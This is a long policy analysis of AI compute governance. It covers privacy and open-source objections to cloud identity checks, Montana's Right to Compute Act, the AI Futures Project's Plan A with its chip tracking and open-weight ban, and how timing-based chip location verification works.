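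Alexander goes too far when he says that the Trump administration's conditions of January 2026 are "a substantial fraction of the way" to Plan A's. They apply only to certain chip sales to China and Macau, whereas Plan A would cover every factory, buyer and data center for AI chips in the United States and China. He is more candid about other drawbacks, including an end to new open-weight models after 2030 and possible taxes on consumer hardware, and he stresses that even Plan A does not project that governments will adopt it before 2028 or 2029.

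The comparison with medicines also doesn't cover the plan's two most demanding requirements, the power to halt chips remotely and the duty to prove what code a data center is running. A drug inspector counts pills and checks locks but can't disable the pills from a distance. Remote shutdown would give two governments control over machines that businesses and the public depend on, which a register of factories doesn't do. As for proving what code is running, Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that this kind of check was impossible without access to the code or data. If confidential computing matures, a data center may be able to supply the proof without revealing its customers' secrets. Otherwise the two governments will have to choose between inspecting the code and doing without the proof.

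## The privacy advocates' case against identity checks in the cloud

Plan A would register the companies that own AI chips. The identity checks that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 extended to much smaller customers, including anyone abroad who rented a small web server from an American company. Most of the arguments against identity checks in the cloud appear in the detailed letters that privacy advocates and the cloud industry sent in response. The proposal's AI-reporting section lost its legal basis in January 2025, but the 2021 order behind the identity checks is still in force, so Commerce could revive them.

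### What Commerce proposed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require every US cloud provider to write and follow a Customer Identification Program, a set of procedures for finding out who its customers are. Providers would have to collect almost everything on the 2021 order's list from each foreign customer, including name, address, payment details (a card number, account number or cryptocurrency wallet) and the time of every login. They would also have to ask where the customer would use the service. The bureau left out the national identification number because public comments convinced it that checking the numbers would be burdensome and unnecessary. The same duty would apply to each foreign beneficial owner of a company that opened an account.

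Providers could verify identities with documents, other means, or both. They would have to keep the customer's information, along with "a copy or description" of any document they relied on, for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have to run the same checks, and the American provider would have to drop resellers that did not.

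The proposal was less clear about Americans. In its explanation, BIS wrote that providers would collect the minimum data from all prospective customers and verify only the foreign ones. The proposed regulation itself listed the data only for foreign customers, and it exempted an account once the provider had established that the customer and all its owners were "U.S. persons". That term covered citizens, green card holders, companies organized under US law and anyone located in the United States. Under either version, providers would have to find out which customers were foreign.

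Providers would keep the identity records themselves and send the Commerce Department an annual certification with figures such as how many customers and unverified foreign accounts they had. But a provider would have to give the government a foreign customer's identity, payment details and login records within 15 days of learning that the customer was using its service to train a large AI model with possible uses in cyberattacks. The report would also include the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates of the training, the type of chip, and the customer's precautions against theft of the model.

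### Three letters

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) is a nonprofit that has worked on digital privacy for more than 25 years. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) is a trade association for cloud providers, data centers, web hosts and domain-name companies. Its members would have paid for the checks, and its letter is as much about cost as about privacy. The third letter, *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), comes from the Consumer Choice Center, which campaigns for consumers' freedom of choice. None of the three groups defended attackers' anonymity, but they wanted quite different things.

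| Group | What it accepted | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Democracy & Technology | The goal of keeping foreign attackers off US servers | Drop or limit the training reports; specify acceptable proof of US status and destroy it promptly after the check; keep less data on foreigners, for less time |
| Internet Infrastructure Coalition | The urgency of the problem, and rules that take account of risk | Withdraw the proposal; failing that, tighten the definitions, list steps that guarantee compliance, and let providers rely on customers' own statements about their AI models |
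| Consumer Choice Center | The intention to target hostile foreigners, and providers' freedom to design their own checks | Rewrite the rule entirely, removing the privacy risks to domestic users and the new powers for law enforcement |

### Checking foreigners means checking everyone

All three groups objected that a provider cannot identify its foreign customers without also questioning its American ones. Suppose a web designer in Ohio rents a server for $5 a month and ticks a box to say she is American. A foreign attacker could tick the same box, so BIS required "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claimed to be a US person. The provider therefore needs some evidence from her, even though the rule was meant to identify foreign customers.

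The Center for Democracy and Technology considered what evidence would show that a cloud customer is a US person. It concluded that only a US passport, a green card and possibly a birth certificate would do, because foreign visitors can get driver's licenses. This is stricter than the customer verification proposal, which counted anyone located in the United States as a US person, so proof that a customer lives in Ohio might have been enough. But an online business can't easily confirm where a customer is, since software that disguises an IP address is cheap. An American working in Berlin would need to prove citizenship instead.

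The best reply is that BIS asked only for a "reasonable belief" about identity and told providers to fit their checks to their size, services and customers. For a $5 server, a provider might check whether the designer's bank card, telephone number and login address all point to the same country, without asking for a passport. BIS also invited comments on whether providers should have to delete the data of customers who turned out to be American.

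The Internet Infrastructure Coalition supported risk-based checks but complained that BIS gave no standard for judging them. A provider that misjudged what was required faced a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and its managers could face prison for willful violations. The coalition expected cautious companies to demand identification from everyone, so that Americans would in effect need "a license to use the Internet".

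Clearer guidance would have answered the complaint about papers, but providers would still have had to check Americans. The objection to those checks therefore applies to any rule that treats customers differently by nationality. How much it matters depends on whom the rule covers. For the same reason, the remote access rule of November 2026 requires large foreign data centers to ask their business customers who owns them. The 2024 proposal would have covered people with a personal website.

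### Stored documents and thieves

CDT predicted that many providers would keep copies of passports and green cards, even those of Americans, to show auditors they had done the checks. The files would attract the same attackers BIS wanted to stop. The Consumer Choice Center made the same point about the names, card numbers and telephone numbers that thousands of providers would hold for years.

Neither letter gave an example of such a theft, but the chat service Discord has since reported a close parallel. In October 2025 it announced that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents from an outside contractor. Users had sent in the photographs to prove their age.

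BIS had anticipated some of these concerns. Its rule would let providers keep a written description of a foreign customer's document, such as a passport, instead of an image. They would not have to keep Americans' documents at all. They would also have to limit access to staff who needed the records and protect the files with encryption or similar methods. Cloud companies already hold card details and email addresses for many of their customers, so part of the risk exists without any rule.

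These safeguards were weaker than they look because the proposal let a nervous provider keep the images anyway. CDT recommended making prompt destruction of Americans' documents a condition of compliance. That change would remove most of the objection to storing Americans' passports. Providers would still need to keep some record to trace a foreign attacker later, and thieves could steal that record too.

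### Journalists, dissidents and anonymous accounts

CDT said a leak of identity papers could badly hurt some Americans, such as journalists, dissidents and frequent business travelers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition was more concerned about people living under repressive governments. Many of them rely on American forums and file storage, and on virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's internet traffic and hide it from the local network. As foreigners they would face the full check, and a provider that could not verify them might have to turn them away.

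The reseller provisions add to this concern. A dissident who rented an American server through a company in her own country would leave her name, address and login history with that company. Her government could order the company to hand over the records or send the police to collect them, and American rules on who may see them would do little to protect her.

Defenders can answer that the check covers only the person who opens an account, not everyone who uses the server. An exile group in Paris could identify itself, rent a server and let people at home connect without giving their names. Few accounts are fully anonymous today. In public comments in 2021, companies told BIS that they normally require an email address and a payment method, and most payment methods are tied to a name. BIS also wanted providers to offer redress to legitimate customers who failed the check, and allowed providers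 to give a customer limited access in the meantime.

The remaining objection concerns customers who pay with cryptocurrency and give an invented name. The proposal would have deliberately prevented this, because attackers do it too and a provider can't tell in advance which anonymous customers are attackers. The objection is therefore to identity checks themselves, and no redrafting of the proposal would resolve it.

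The privacy objection to identity checks is serious for cheap servers but weak for large AI projects. A company that rents thousands of advanced AI chips negotiates a price, signs a contract and pays millions of dollars, so the provider already has its name on file.

### Heavier records for foreigners

The two-year retention period starts only when the customer closes the account or stops using it. Suppose a programmer in Brazil opens an account in 2025 and closes it in 2030. Until 2032, the provider would keep records of her logins going back to 2025, showing where she was and when she worked. The rule would not require such records for an American with an identical account.

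CDT considered the identity-check requirement disproportionate because it applied to every foreign customer, though only a few of them attack anyone. It also thought the requirement conflicted with the European Union's data protection law, which in many circumstances requires companies to delete personal data they no longer use. Foreign customers might move to providers outside the United States, some of them less secure, where they would be easier targets for attackers.

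BIS defended the two-year retention period as the time law enforcement needs to obtain records once it suspects an account. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some records, because attackers abandon servers quickly and victims may discover a break-in months later. But it does not explain why investigators need every login of every foreign customer. BIS wrote only that European law either did not protect the data or exempted it, and did not go through the data field by field.

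CDT asked for fewer data fields and a shorter retention period, which Commerce could grant without giving up identity checks. Any rule issued under the 2021 order would still treat foreigners differently, because the order requires Commerce to have their identities verified.

### Models that "could be used" for harm

CDT objected to the AI training reports because it believed they would violate the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law. It also thought they would cover far too many models.

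BIS proposed to cover any large model with capabilities that "could be used to aid or automate" malicious cyber activity. Its examples included finding software vulnerabilities, running denial-of-service attacks, "social engineering" (tricking people into giving up access) and generating misinformation. CDT replied that models which help programmers write code can already help attackers write tools, and that a model needs no coding ability to produce false text or images. Almost every generative model would therefore be covered. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought the wording could cover a program that only generated telephone numbers for a fraudster to dial.

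BIS partly addressed this in its proposal. It planned to publish technical conditions for deciding which models counted, and it mentioned training compute as a possible test. If it had used the Biden order's threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, the reports would not have covered any existing model at first. But BIS had not published the conditions when it asked for comments, so critics had to judge the definition without knowing the threshold that would determine its scope. BIS also planned to issue and revise the conditions as "interpretive rules", which agencies can generally change without seeking public comment.

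The coalition also said that providers cannot know when a customer is training an AI model. That is overstated, since billing records, power use and network traffic often reveal a large training run. However, they don't show whether the finished model would help an attacker, which was the test in the proposal's wording. The coalition asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' statements. This would have protected providers from blame, but a customer with something to hide would have lied.

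These are faults of the draft. A fixed compute threshold would have cured most of them.

### Blogs, proxies and photo folders

The rules applied to any service, including free trials, that provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" on which the customer can run software "that is not predefined". BIS did not define "predefined", and in its explanation it said the rules also covered content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution. A content delivery network keeps copies of web pages close to readers so they load faster. A proxy passes on a user's traffic and hides its origin from websites. Domain name resolution turns a web address into the number that computers use to find the site.

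The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the explanation contradicted the definition, because customers can't meaningfully run their own software on these services. If storing or passing on a customer's data was enough to bring a service under the rule, the rule might cover email, blogs and stored family photographs. The Consumer Choice Center read the definition as covering essentially any cloud service. Some companies wanted it to be that broad. According to the coalition, the Motion Picture Association had asked for an interpretation covering all domain registration, online advertising and payment processing.

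Some lawyers did not share the alarm. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* suggested that the rules would cover a comparatively narrow set of providers, made up of the best-known large cloud companies, certain data center operators and some services central to the internet. BIS estimated that between 25 and 1,837 companies might be affected. The coalition thought a census category with more than 17,000 companies was a better match.

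A range from 25 to 17,000 is good evidence that the definition was unclear, whichever reading was right. Commerce could clarify it by defining "software" and "predefined", as the coalition asked, and by exempting services on which customers don't run anything of their own. Exempting small servers would be harder, because BIS rejected an exemption even for small providers on the grounds that attackers could move to them. A rule about large AI training runs would not need to cover small servers.

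### What the checks would cost

BIS put the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. It assumed that a manager would take about 20 minutes to check a customer, at a cost of $39, and that each provider would open 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year that needed checking. Even 1,000 accounts per provider comes to only about 1.8 million checks a year across the industry. The coalition found this absurd, given that the web has nearly 200 million active sites.

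The coalition also cited a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up a program. These numbers probably overstate the cost of a simple check, because banks examine much more than a name and a payment card. But BIS's own numbers seem implausibly low. At BIS's price per check, a provider that opened 100,000 foreign accounts a year would spend $3.9 million, which is 100 times what BIS estimated for the busiest provider. The provider would also have to distinguish those customers from Americans, whom BIS did not count.

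The cost of identity checks affects privacy because small companies have less money to protect the records they must collect. They are also the most likely to hire a contractor to check identities, which means another company holds the customers' documents.

### Whether identity checks stop attackers

A loss of privacy is harder to justify if identity checks don't prevent attacks, and opponents had some official support for doubting that they would. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quoted a September 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which concluded that the checks in the 2021 order "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers. Determined attackers could use stolen identities, break into a legitimate customer's account or rent servers abroad. The committee expected the checks to increase demand for stolen identities.

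The committee's members are mostly executives of telecommunications and technology companies. It was judging the 2021 version of the checks, which included national identification numbers, and it reported that nobody had shown it a rigorous study of the trade-offs. Its conclusion is therefore an informed opinion, and BIS offered no measurements to support the opposite view.

The Consumer Choice Center argued that the police can already get what they need with a warrant, but a warrant only produces the records a company has. If the account holder gave a false name, investigators get that name, and BIS complained that foreign resellers might not record identities at all. Identity checks would at least make attackers buy or steal an identity, which would deter careless attackers more than professionals or foreign intelligence services. On the evidence in these letters, that is a small and uncertain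 benefit to weigh against keeping records on every foreign customer.

### The exemption and its price

BIS offered providers a possible exemption from the identity checks. If a provider set up a program to detect and stop abuse of its service, Commerce could exempt it from running a Customer Identification Program, though not from reporting AI training. The abuse-prevention program had to look for "red flags" such as suspicious identity papers or unusual account activity. Commerce would also consider whether the provider shared threat information with other companies, using methods that protect privacy, and whether it voluntarily helped law enforcement investigate attacks.

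The Consumer Choice Center feared that this last factor would reward companies for giving the police more customer information than the law requires. BIS called the cooperation voluntary and required it to be consistent with other laws, so the center's letter overstates the point by describing it as forced, but the incentive was real. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that few companies would invest in earning an exemption, because BIS set no deadline for decisions and could revoke an exemption at any time.

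The exemption is an awkward trade-off for privacy advocates because it spares customers the paperwork but has the provider monitor their behavior instead. The coalition preferred this approach, and pointed out that cloud providers already analyze account data automatically and compare a customer's activity with past behavior. A dissident might prefer monitoring to handing over a passport, while a company with trade secrets might rather show identification.

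### The rules of 2026

The 2024 letters concern a different kind of rule from the ones now in force. The remote access rule applies to large foreign data centers and depends on where companies are headquartered, so the arguments about anonymous bloggers and $5 servers barely apply to it. The arguments about identity records apply better to the January 2026 conditions on chip sales to China, because the lists of remote users that sellers must give BIS may include individuals.

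It is unclear whether the best-known American digital-rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, have taken a position on either rule. They have until 19 January 2027 to send BIS comments on the remote access rule.

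## The case from open-source developers and libertarians

Many open-source developers and libertarians object to any requirement that people get permission or identify themselves in order to compute, whereas privacy advocates worry mostly about the records that identity checks leave behind. They see a computer as a general tool for thinking, writing and publishing, and think the state has no more right to register processors than to register notebooks.

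Open-source developers and libertarians start from the fact that one graphics card can draw a game, edit a wedding video, simulate a protein or train a small language model, depending on the software its owner loads. To prevent just one of those uses, a government has to restrict the card or watch the owner. Romania's communist government did this with typewriters in 1983, when it made owners register their machines with the police and hand in a sample of the type so that officers could trace anonymous leaflets.

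Critics also argue that monitoring harms volunteer developers, that it has to spread from data centers to home computers, and that it concentrates power in the state and the largest companies. They often make all three claims together, but each depends on different facts.

### Montana's right to compute

Free-market groups want to write computational freedom into law. Montana did so in April 2025, when Governor Greg Gianforte signed a bill from Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov. Legislators across the 50 states had 986 AI bills before them that session, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, praises Montana for making freedom the default and making the government justify any exception.

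The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) limits how state and local bodies can restrict people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes. A restriction that infringes people's rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. US courts apply a similar test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that limit fundamental rights, and many laws fail it. The Act's definition of computational resources includes hardware, software, algorithms, networks, sensors, cryptography and even analog tools.

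The act's open-ended list of compelling interests includes stopping fraud, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, preventing nuisances from data center buildings, and requiring a risk management policy for critical infrastructure run by AI. An earlier draft, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), accepted only interests "in public health or safety", so legislators widened the grounds for restriction before they passed the bill. They also softened the duty concerning critical infrastructure. The bill's original title, which Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists, required shutdowns of critical infrastructure controlled by AI.

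Montana's act does almost nothing about chip tracking or customer verification. It binds only the state, its counties and its towns, and it expressly leaves federal law unchanged, while every US rule on these subjects is federal. Even a state identity check might survive the act. Montana's lawyers could argue that the check restricts nothing, because a customer who shows a driver's license can still use the server as she likes. Her lawyers could answer that the act counts a "condition" or "permit" as a government action. The legislature can also remove a purpose from the act's protection by making that purpose unlawful.

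New Hampshire legislators proposed a similar right in 2025 as an amendment to the state constitution. Laws of this kind may change how state politicians argue about computing, but data centers in Montana still have the same duties under federal export rules as those in other states.

### Developers without a company

Rules that require identifying the developer are easier for companies to follow than for informal groups. Google could easily assemble the company documents that Egan and Heim's scheme requires from a large customer. A group of forty volunteers in twelve countries who pool donations to train a model would have no registration papers or owners, and some members might know one another only by screen names. If one of them rented the chips on her own credit card, she would become the customer, and any report to the government would name her. A cautious provider might turn the group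 away.

The volunteers could form a nonprofit or work through a university. That would cost money and end their anonymity, whereas a large company already has lawyers and a registered address. The rule would therefore favor large companies even if nobody intended it to.

Volunteers mostly adapt and test models that companies have released, which takes little compute. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* estimates that training a leading open-weight model from scratch cost more than $100 million in 2026. Most such models come from Chinese technology companies. No volunteer group is near Egan and Heim's threshold.

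Volunteers have more to lose from restrictions on the companies that release models. The January 2026 conditions on chip sales to China already impose one such restriction by limiting who may receive trained weights. Publishing an open-weight model gives the weights to everyone. Although the conditions cover few chips, read literally they treat publication as an unauthorized transfer, so a Chinese buyer's cloud customer would need BIS's consent to release a model it trained on those chips.

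Under the remote access rule, a data center may need a license if its customer provides a restricted company with AI models. If publishing a model for anyone to download counts as providing it to a Chinese company, the rule could burden every open-weight developer that rents from a large foreign data center. While BIS is still taking comments, open-source groups could ask it to reject that interpretation.

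Either restriction would fit poorly with the rest of US policy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which *The White House's plan for open models* reproduces with comments, encourages open-weight models for the reasons their supporters usually give. Start-ups can use the models without depending on one supplier, businesses can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and academics can run experiments that need access to the weights. The Biden administration did not restrict open weights either. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended collecting evidence first.

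Businesses have their own reasons to want open models. In an August letter, Microsoft (2026) argued that American leadership in AI depends on an open ecosystem rather than a single frontier model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* points to the "harness", the software around a model that fits it to a task such as writing code. Anyone can build a harness for an open model, while the owner of a closed model will build only a few.

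Not all of these supporters oppose monitoring. Microsoft, for example, proposed in 2023 that the government license the most capable models and the data centers that run them, and that cloud providers verify their customers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw that proposal as the start of a battle over control of compute. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends an intermediate position, "selective openness", partly to preserve the option of releasing more capable models safely later.

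### Plan A's ban on new open-weight models

Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scheme for joint US and Chinese regulation, neither country would let companies train new open-weight models after 2030. People could keep the models they had, and nobody would look for copies. A volunteer in 2035 could still run and modify a model from 2030 but would have no newer one.

Scott Alexander, who defends the plan, says the ban would reduce freedom but denies that it involves surveillance, since open-weight models would disappear because companies stopped making them. He also doubts that the ban would remove many models, because few companies will want to give away a leading model if training one costs $10 billion in 2030. He expects governments to act against open-weight models anyway once they match the best closed ones at hacking, because a developer cannot add safeguards to a model that people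 have already downloaded.

These replies address the charge that the ban requires searches, but they leave the complaint about volunteers mostly unanswered. In place of open weights, the plan would make companies publish the research behind their models, so that anyone with as much compute could build something similar. According to Alexander, the project forecasts that under the plan, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute in 2035. That would help a company in Canada or France, but a volunteer group that read the research could not afford the compute to use it.

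In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project gives two reasons for preferring published research. Training code and data are easier to audit than finished weights, which nobody can yet interpret well. Published research is also harder to abuse, because removing the safeguards from a finished model takes far less compute than training an unguarded one from scratch. The abuse argument is strong, but the auditing argument is weaker than it first appears, as a member of the project conceded in the discussion below the reply, because most of the training data would stay in a closed database that outsiders could examine only through AI systems.

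When a critic complained about the publication ban, a co-author of Plan A replied that the plan "would still work OK" without it. Two governments can track chips and limit training runs whether or not companies publish the results. The objection on behalf of open-source developers is therefore a good reason to reject bans on publication, including the narrow one in the January 2026 conditions, but a weak reason to reject chip tracking.

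### From data centers to home computers

Libertarians also argue that monitoring cannot stay limited to data centers. A rule meant to prevent the training of dangerous models has to cover any hardware that can train one. Chips and algorithms improve every year, so training such a model takes less and less hardware. To remain effective, the rule would have to cover smaller and smaller machines, eventually including the computers people own at home.

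If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling by 30 percent a year, the performance of a $40,000 H100 would cost about $6,700 after five years and $1,100 after ten. Training a leading model takes thousands of H100s, but rules that apply to a class of chip would by then cover hardware a hobbyist can afford.

Plan A's defenders accept much of this. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the deal between the United States and China would stop working once academic-grade hardware could train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide a few supercomputers. Preventing that entirely, he adds, might require measures that look authoritarian or a general economic slowdown. He instead proposes that the two governments use the deal to make AI safe before that happens, within a decade or two, after which they would no longer need it. Whether they would give up their powers on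 schedule depends on how monitoring systems develop, which cannot be known from the plan itself.

The plan also has a contingency for consumer hardware. It estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, linked together, which nobody could assemble in secret today. But if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, which would act as a tax on buyers. Governments might instead have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that the chips could not train AI, or do both and cap only chips of the old design.

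Alexander finds this reassuring because nobody would need a license for a laptop and, at current growth, output should not double until the mid-2030s. But he makes an exception for an economic boom caused by AI, and Plan A forecasts one, with the economy growing by tens of percent a year and at times by more than 100 percent. Under the plan's assumptions, governments would probably have to use the contingency.

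Some hobbyists object more to redesigned chips than to a tax. Games and AI both rely on multiplying large grids of numbers, so a manufacturer can't leave out the circuits for one of them. It can instead design the chip to train AI slowly, or add a lock that detects AI training. Nvidia tried a lock in 2021, when it sold graphics cards that roughly halved their own speed if they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The company soon accidentally released a driver that disabled the lock on one model, and by 2022 miners had software that removed it from others. The hobbyists object to a stronger lock because it would have to prevent the computer's owner from disabling it.

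Plan A would affect some private owners of AI chips from the start. It would move all AI chips, existing and new, into audited data centers, and inspectors would trace stray chips through the manufacturers' sales records. A hobbyist with a second-hand H100 in the basement or a university department with eight in a server room would have to give up the chips or move them. Alexander's assurance about phones and laptops is correct, but it does not cover these owners.

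Customer verification also can't cover training over the internet when no cloud provider is involved. A method called DiLoCo avoids the need for a very fast network by having each group of machines work through many steps alone before comparing results with the others. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* describes refinements that send the updates in parts while the machines keep working and compress each number to four bits. Together they cut network traffic about a hundredfold compared with the simplest approach. Some projects also split the model itself among machines, so that home graphics cards with little memory can take part.

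Alexander estimates that the largest decentralized training run so far was about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, and even that run used data-center chips in several places. A government therefore has no reason at present to watch home computers for such runs.

Defenders of the current US rules can also answer that those rules concern equipment worth millions of dollars. The chips needed to reach the remote access rule's threshold would cost around $30 million. The rule is also meant to deny computing power to Chinese companies, which it can do without covering gaming computers, however fast they become. This answer doesn't work for Executive Order 13984, which has no minimum size, though the order's breadth has nothing to do with improving chips.

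| Who | US rules on 4 December 2026 | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Gamer in Ohio with a graphics card | No check | No check at first; later perhaps a tax or a redesigned card |
| Hobbyist in Ohio with a second-hand H100 at home | No check | Chip moves to an audited data center |
| American volunteers renting eight H100s in the United States | No federal identity check | Training only in audited data centers, with public logs |
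| Company releasing a new open-weight model | No general ban; needs BIS's agreement if it trained the model on chips sold under the January 2026 conditions | Banned after 2030 |

The argument about home computers is a sound objection to a permanent limit on dangerous models, but not to export controls. People who accept a limit on those models as a temporary measure have to say when it ends.

### Power over compute

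The specialist in AI workloads who advised the US government on chip export controls makes the broadest case against heavy control. The specialist argues that whether slowing AI makes the world safer depends on how governments do it. Some proposals would put the world's supply of compute under a single regime. Whoever ran that regime would hold great power, because the controls would have to be severe and so much of the economy depends on the chips. Ambitious politicians could use that power to make their rule permanent, which the specialist thinks is especially likely while democracies are weakening.

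The argument then relies on a value judgment that a permanent tyranny might involve so much suffering that it would be worse than human extinction. If so, a small reduction in the risk from AI does not automatically justify a small increase in the risk of tyranny. The specialist suspects that severe controls would do more harm than good but claims only that supporters must weigh the two. Because the danger grows as controls become more severe, the specialist can accept milder ones.

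The argument extends to monitoring because officials can't withhold compute from people they can't identify. But a list of chip owners doesn't by itself let anyone switch off a chip, just as a land registry doesn't let officials evict homeowners. The argument is strong against a power to halt computation or decide who may compute, and weaker against a record that officials can consult but not act on.

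Open-source developers add that the largest companies would gain too. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the free teaching project fast.ai, argued in 2023 that licensing and surveillance would concentrate power in the organizations still allowed to build the strongest models, leaving everyone else to use AI on those organizations' terms.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, points out that the plan's monitoring would give governments physical access, through taps on data center cables, to nearly everything people ask AI systems to do. The plan does let consumer services run without storing conversations. But by the critic's account, it caps the chips for fully private use at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, one-millionth of the 100 billion for use without that protection. Another 100 million could run under a weaker, probabilistic privacy guarantee. Because the plan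 would also ban new open-weight models, people who wanted a capable model would have to use the monitored machines.

The critic also objects that the plan has elaborate mechanisms to stop either government from cheating the other but none to make them respect their citizens' privacy. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, similarly argues that states have caused more of history's horrors than companies have, and that Plan A would detect a government that broke the deal but would not prevent it from abusing its new powers.

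The AI Futures Project replies to Krier that the US government already has these powers. It can find out what happens in American data centers, take control of a company's production under the Defense Production Act, and use export controls to block a model's release. In 2026, for example, the government banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable without needing a register of chips, because it feared that people would use the model for hacking and terrorism. It lifted the ban after the company promised more safeguards.

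One reader of that exchange replied that a president who uses such powers today loses political support and may lose in court. The reader argued that a permanent system of inspections and taps would let a president use them with less political and legal risk. A member of the project agreed that Plan A involves governments more than the present system does, and called this a real downside for anyone who expects governments to behave badly.

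The project's stronger argument is that power will concentrate anyway if nobody interferes. According to its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a few companies could soon control the AI systems that do most of the world's work. They could train hidden loyalties into those systems, or a government could quietly order them to, and the public would have no way to tell. If companies had to publish their algorithms and training records, competitors could catch up and outsiders could look for hidden loyalties. Under the plan, anyone could also buy time in the research data centers to run experiments on the latest models, though a public database would record what they did.

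This is a good argument for making AI companies open about their work, and *Is it Actually a Deal?* favors that part of the plan despite its other objections. But a company can publish its training methods without the government knowing who rents eight chips for a week or having a remote switch. The argument supports monitoring the companies that build the most powerful models much more strongly than monitoring their customers.

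Alexander acknowledges that a less idealistic government could pass the ban on open weights and skip the duty to publish research. A commenter on the critique generalized the problem, arguing that any plan to spread power has a nearly identical version that leaves power with the people in charge, and that those people will prefer that version. The plan's author had already asked whether this wasn't equally true of every alternative, including doing nothing. It is, but doing nothing doesn't require building a remote switch that both governments control.

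The argument about power is the strongest of the three. It doesn't depend on whether volunteers can train large models or how fast home computers improve, and the other side accepts its main premise, that control of compute will bring great power. It is also compatible with company-held records and checks on very large customers. It applies most clearly where the same authority can both identify users and cut them off. Plan A would create such an authority, and Executive Order 13984 already provides for one in a limited form, since it combines identity checks on foreign customers with a power to forbid their accounts.

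## Whether chip tracking can stay limited to location

Supporters of the Chip Security Act, a bill meant to stop the smuggling of exported AI chips, say its location verification would report only where a chip is. Such a system could not identify the people who rent the chip or cut off their access. Critics expect that the connection used to check location would later carry other data, and eventually commands to the chip.

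### How a timing check works

The best-known method of locating a chip measures how long a signal takes to travel. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs with a secret cryptographic key and sends back. The signature proves which chip answered, and the server records how long the answer took. GPS would not work well, because satellite signals are easy to fake and often can't get through the walls of a data center (Mulligan, 2025, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

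A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip takes 10 milliseconds to answer a server, the signal traveled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. Radio signals travel about 50 percent faster than light in fiber, so if a cheater might have a radio link, the maximum distance is 1,500 km.

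Suppose a chip is licensed for a data center in Johor, Malaysia, and the landmark server is just across the strait in Singapore. If the chip's answer takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km of the server. If smugglers move it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, an answer over fiber takes at least 26 milliseconds.

Using more servers narrows the area where the chip could be. If two servers are 600 km apart and each gets a reply from the chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 400 km of both. The circles around the two servers overlap in about 73,000 square kilometers, roughly a seventh of either circle. A third server can reduce that area further.

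Smugglers can delay a chip's answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but they can't speed the answer up. Mulligan points out that deliberate delays would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe. A congested network also slows answers, so a fair system would take the fastest of many attempts before raising an alarm.

The secret key is a weaker point, because anyone who extracted it could use a computer in Johor to answer location checks meant for a chip in Shenzhen. A well-funded smuggler might try, although James Petrie, a security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI, told Mulligan that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and very hard to remove.

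Estimates of the method's accuracy vary. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives about 20 miles at best. It attributes the figure to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University but takes it from another news site, Tech Times, and describes no test behind it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defense of the bill, gives about 50 miles. A signal in fiber travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, and a busy network can easily add more delay than that, so the 20-mile figure is believable only for a chip near a landmark server.

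Either figure is good enough to tell Malaysia from China. The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, so a data center there would need a landmark server close by. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an estimate that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips using ordinary rented servers.

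### What a location reading reveals

A reading shows that a particular chip was switched on, connected and in a certain region at a certain time, but not which building it was in. Readings from thousands of chips would show how much computing power a company has in each region and when it adds more, which competitors would like to know. They would not show what the chips are computing. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Mulligan that a timing check "would reveal nothing about what's going on inside the chip".

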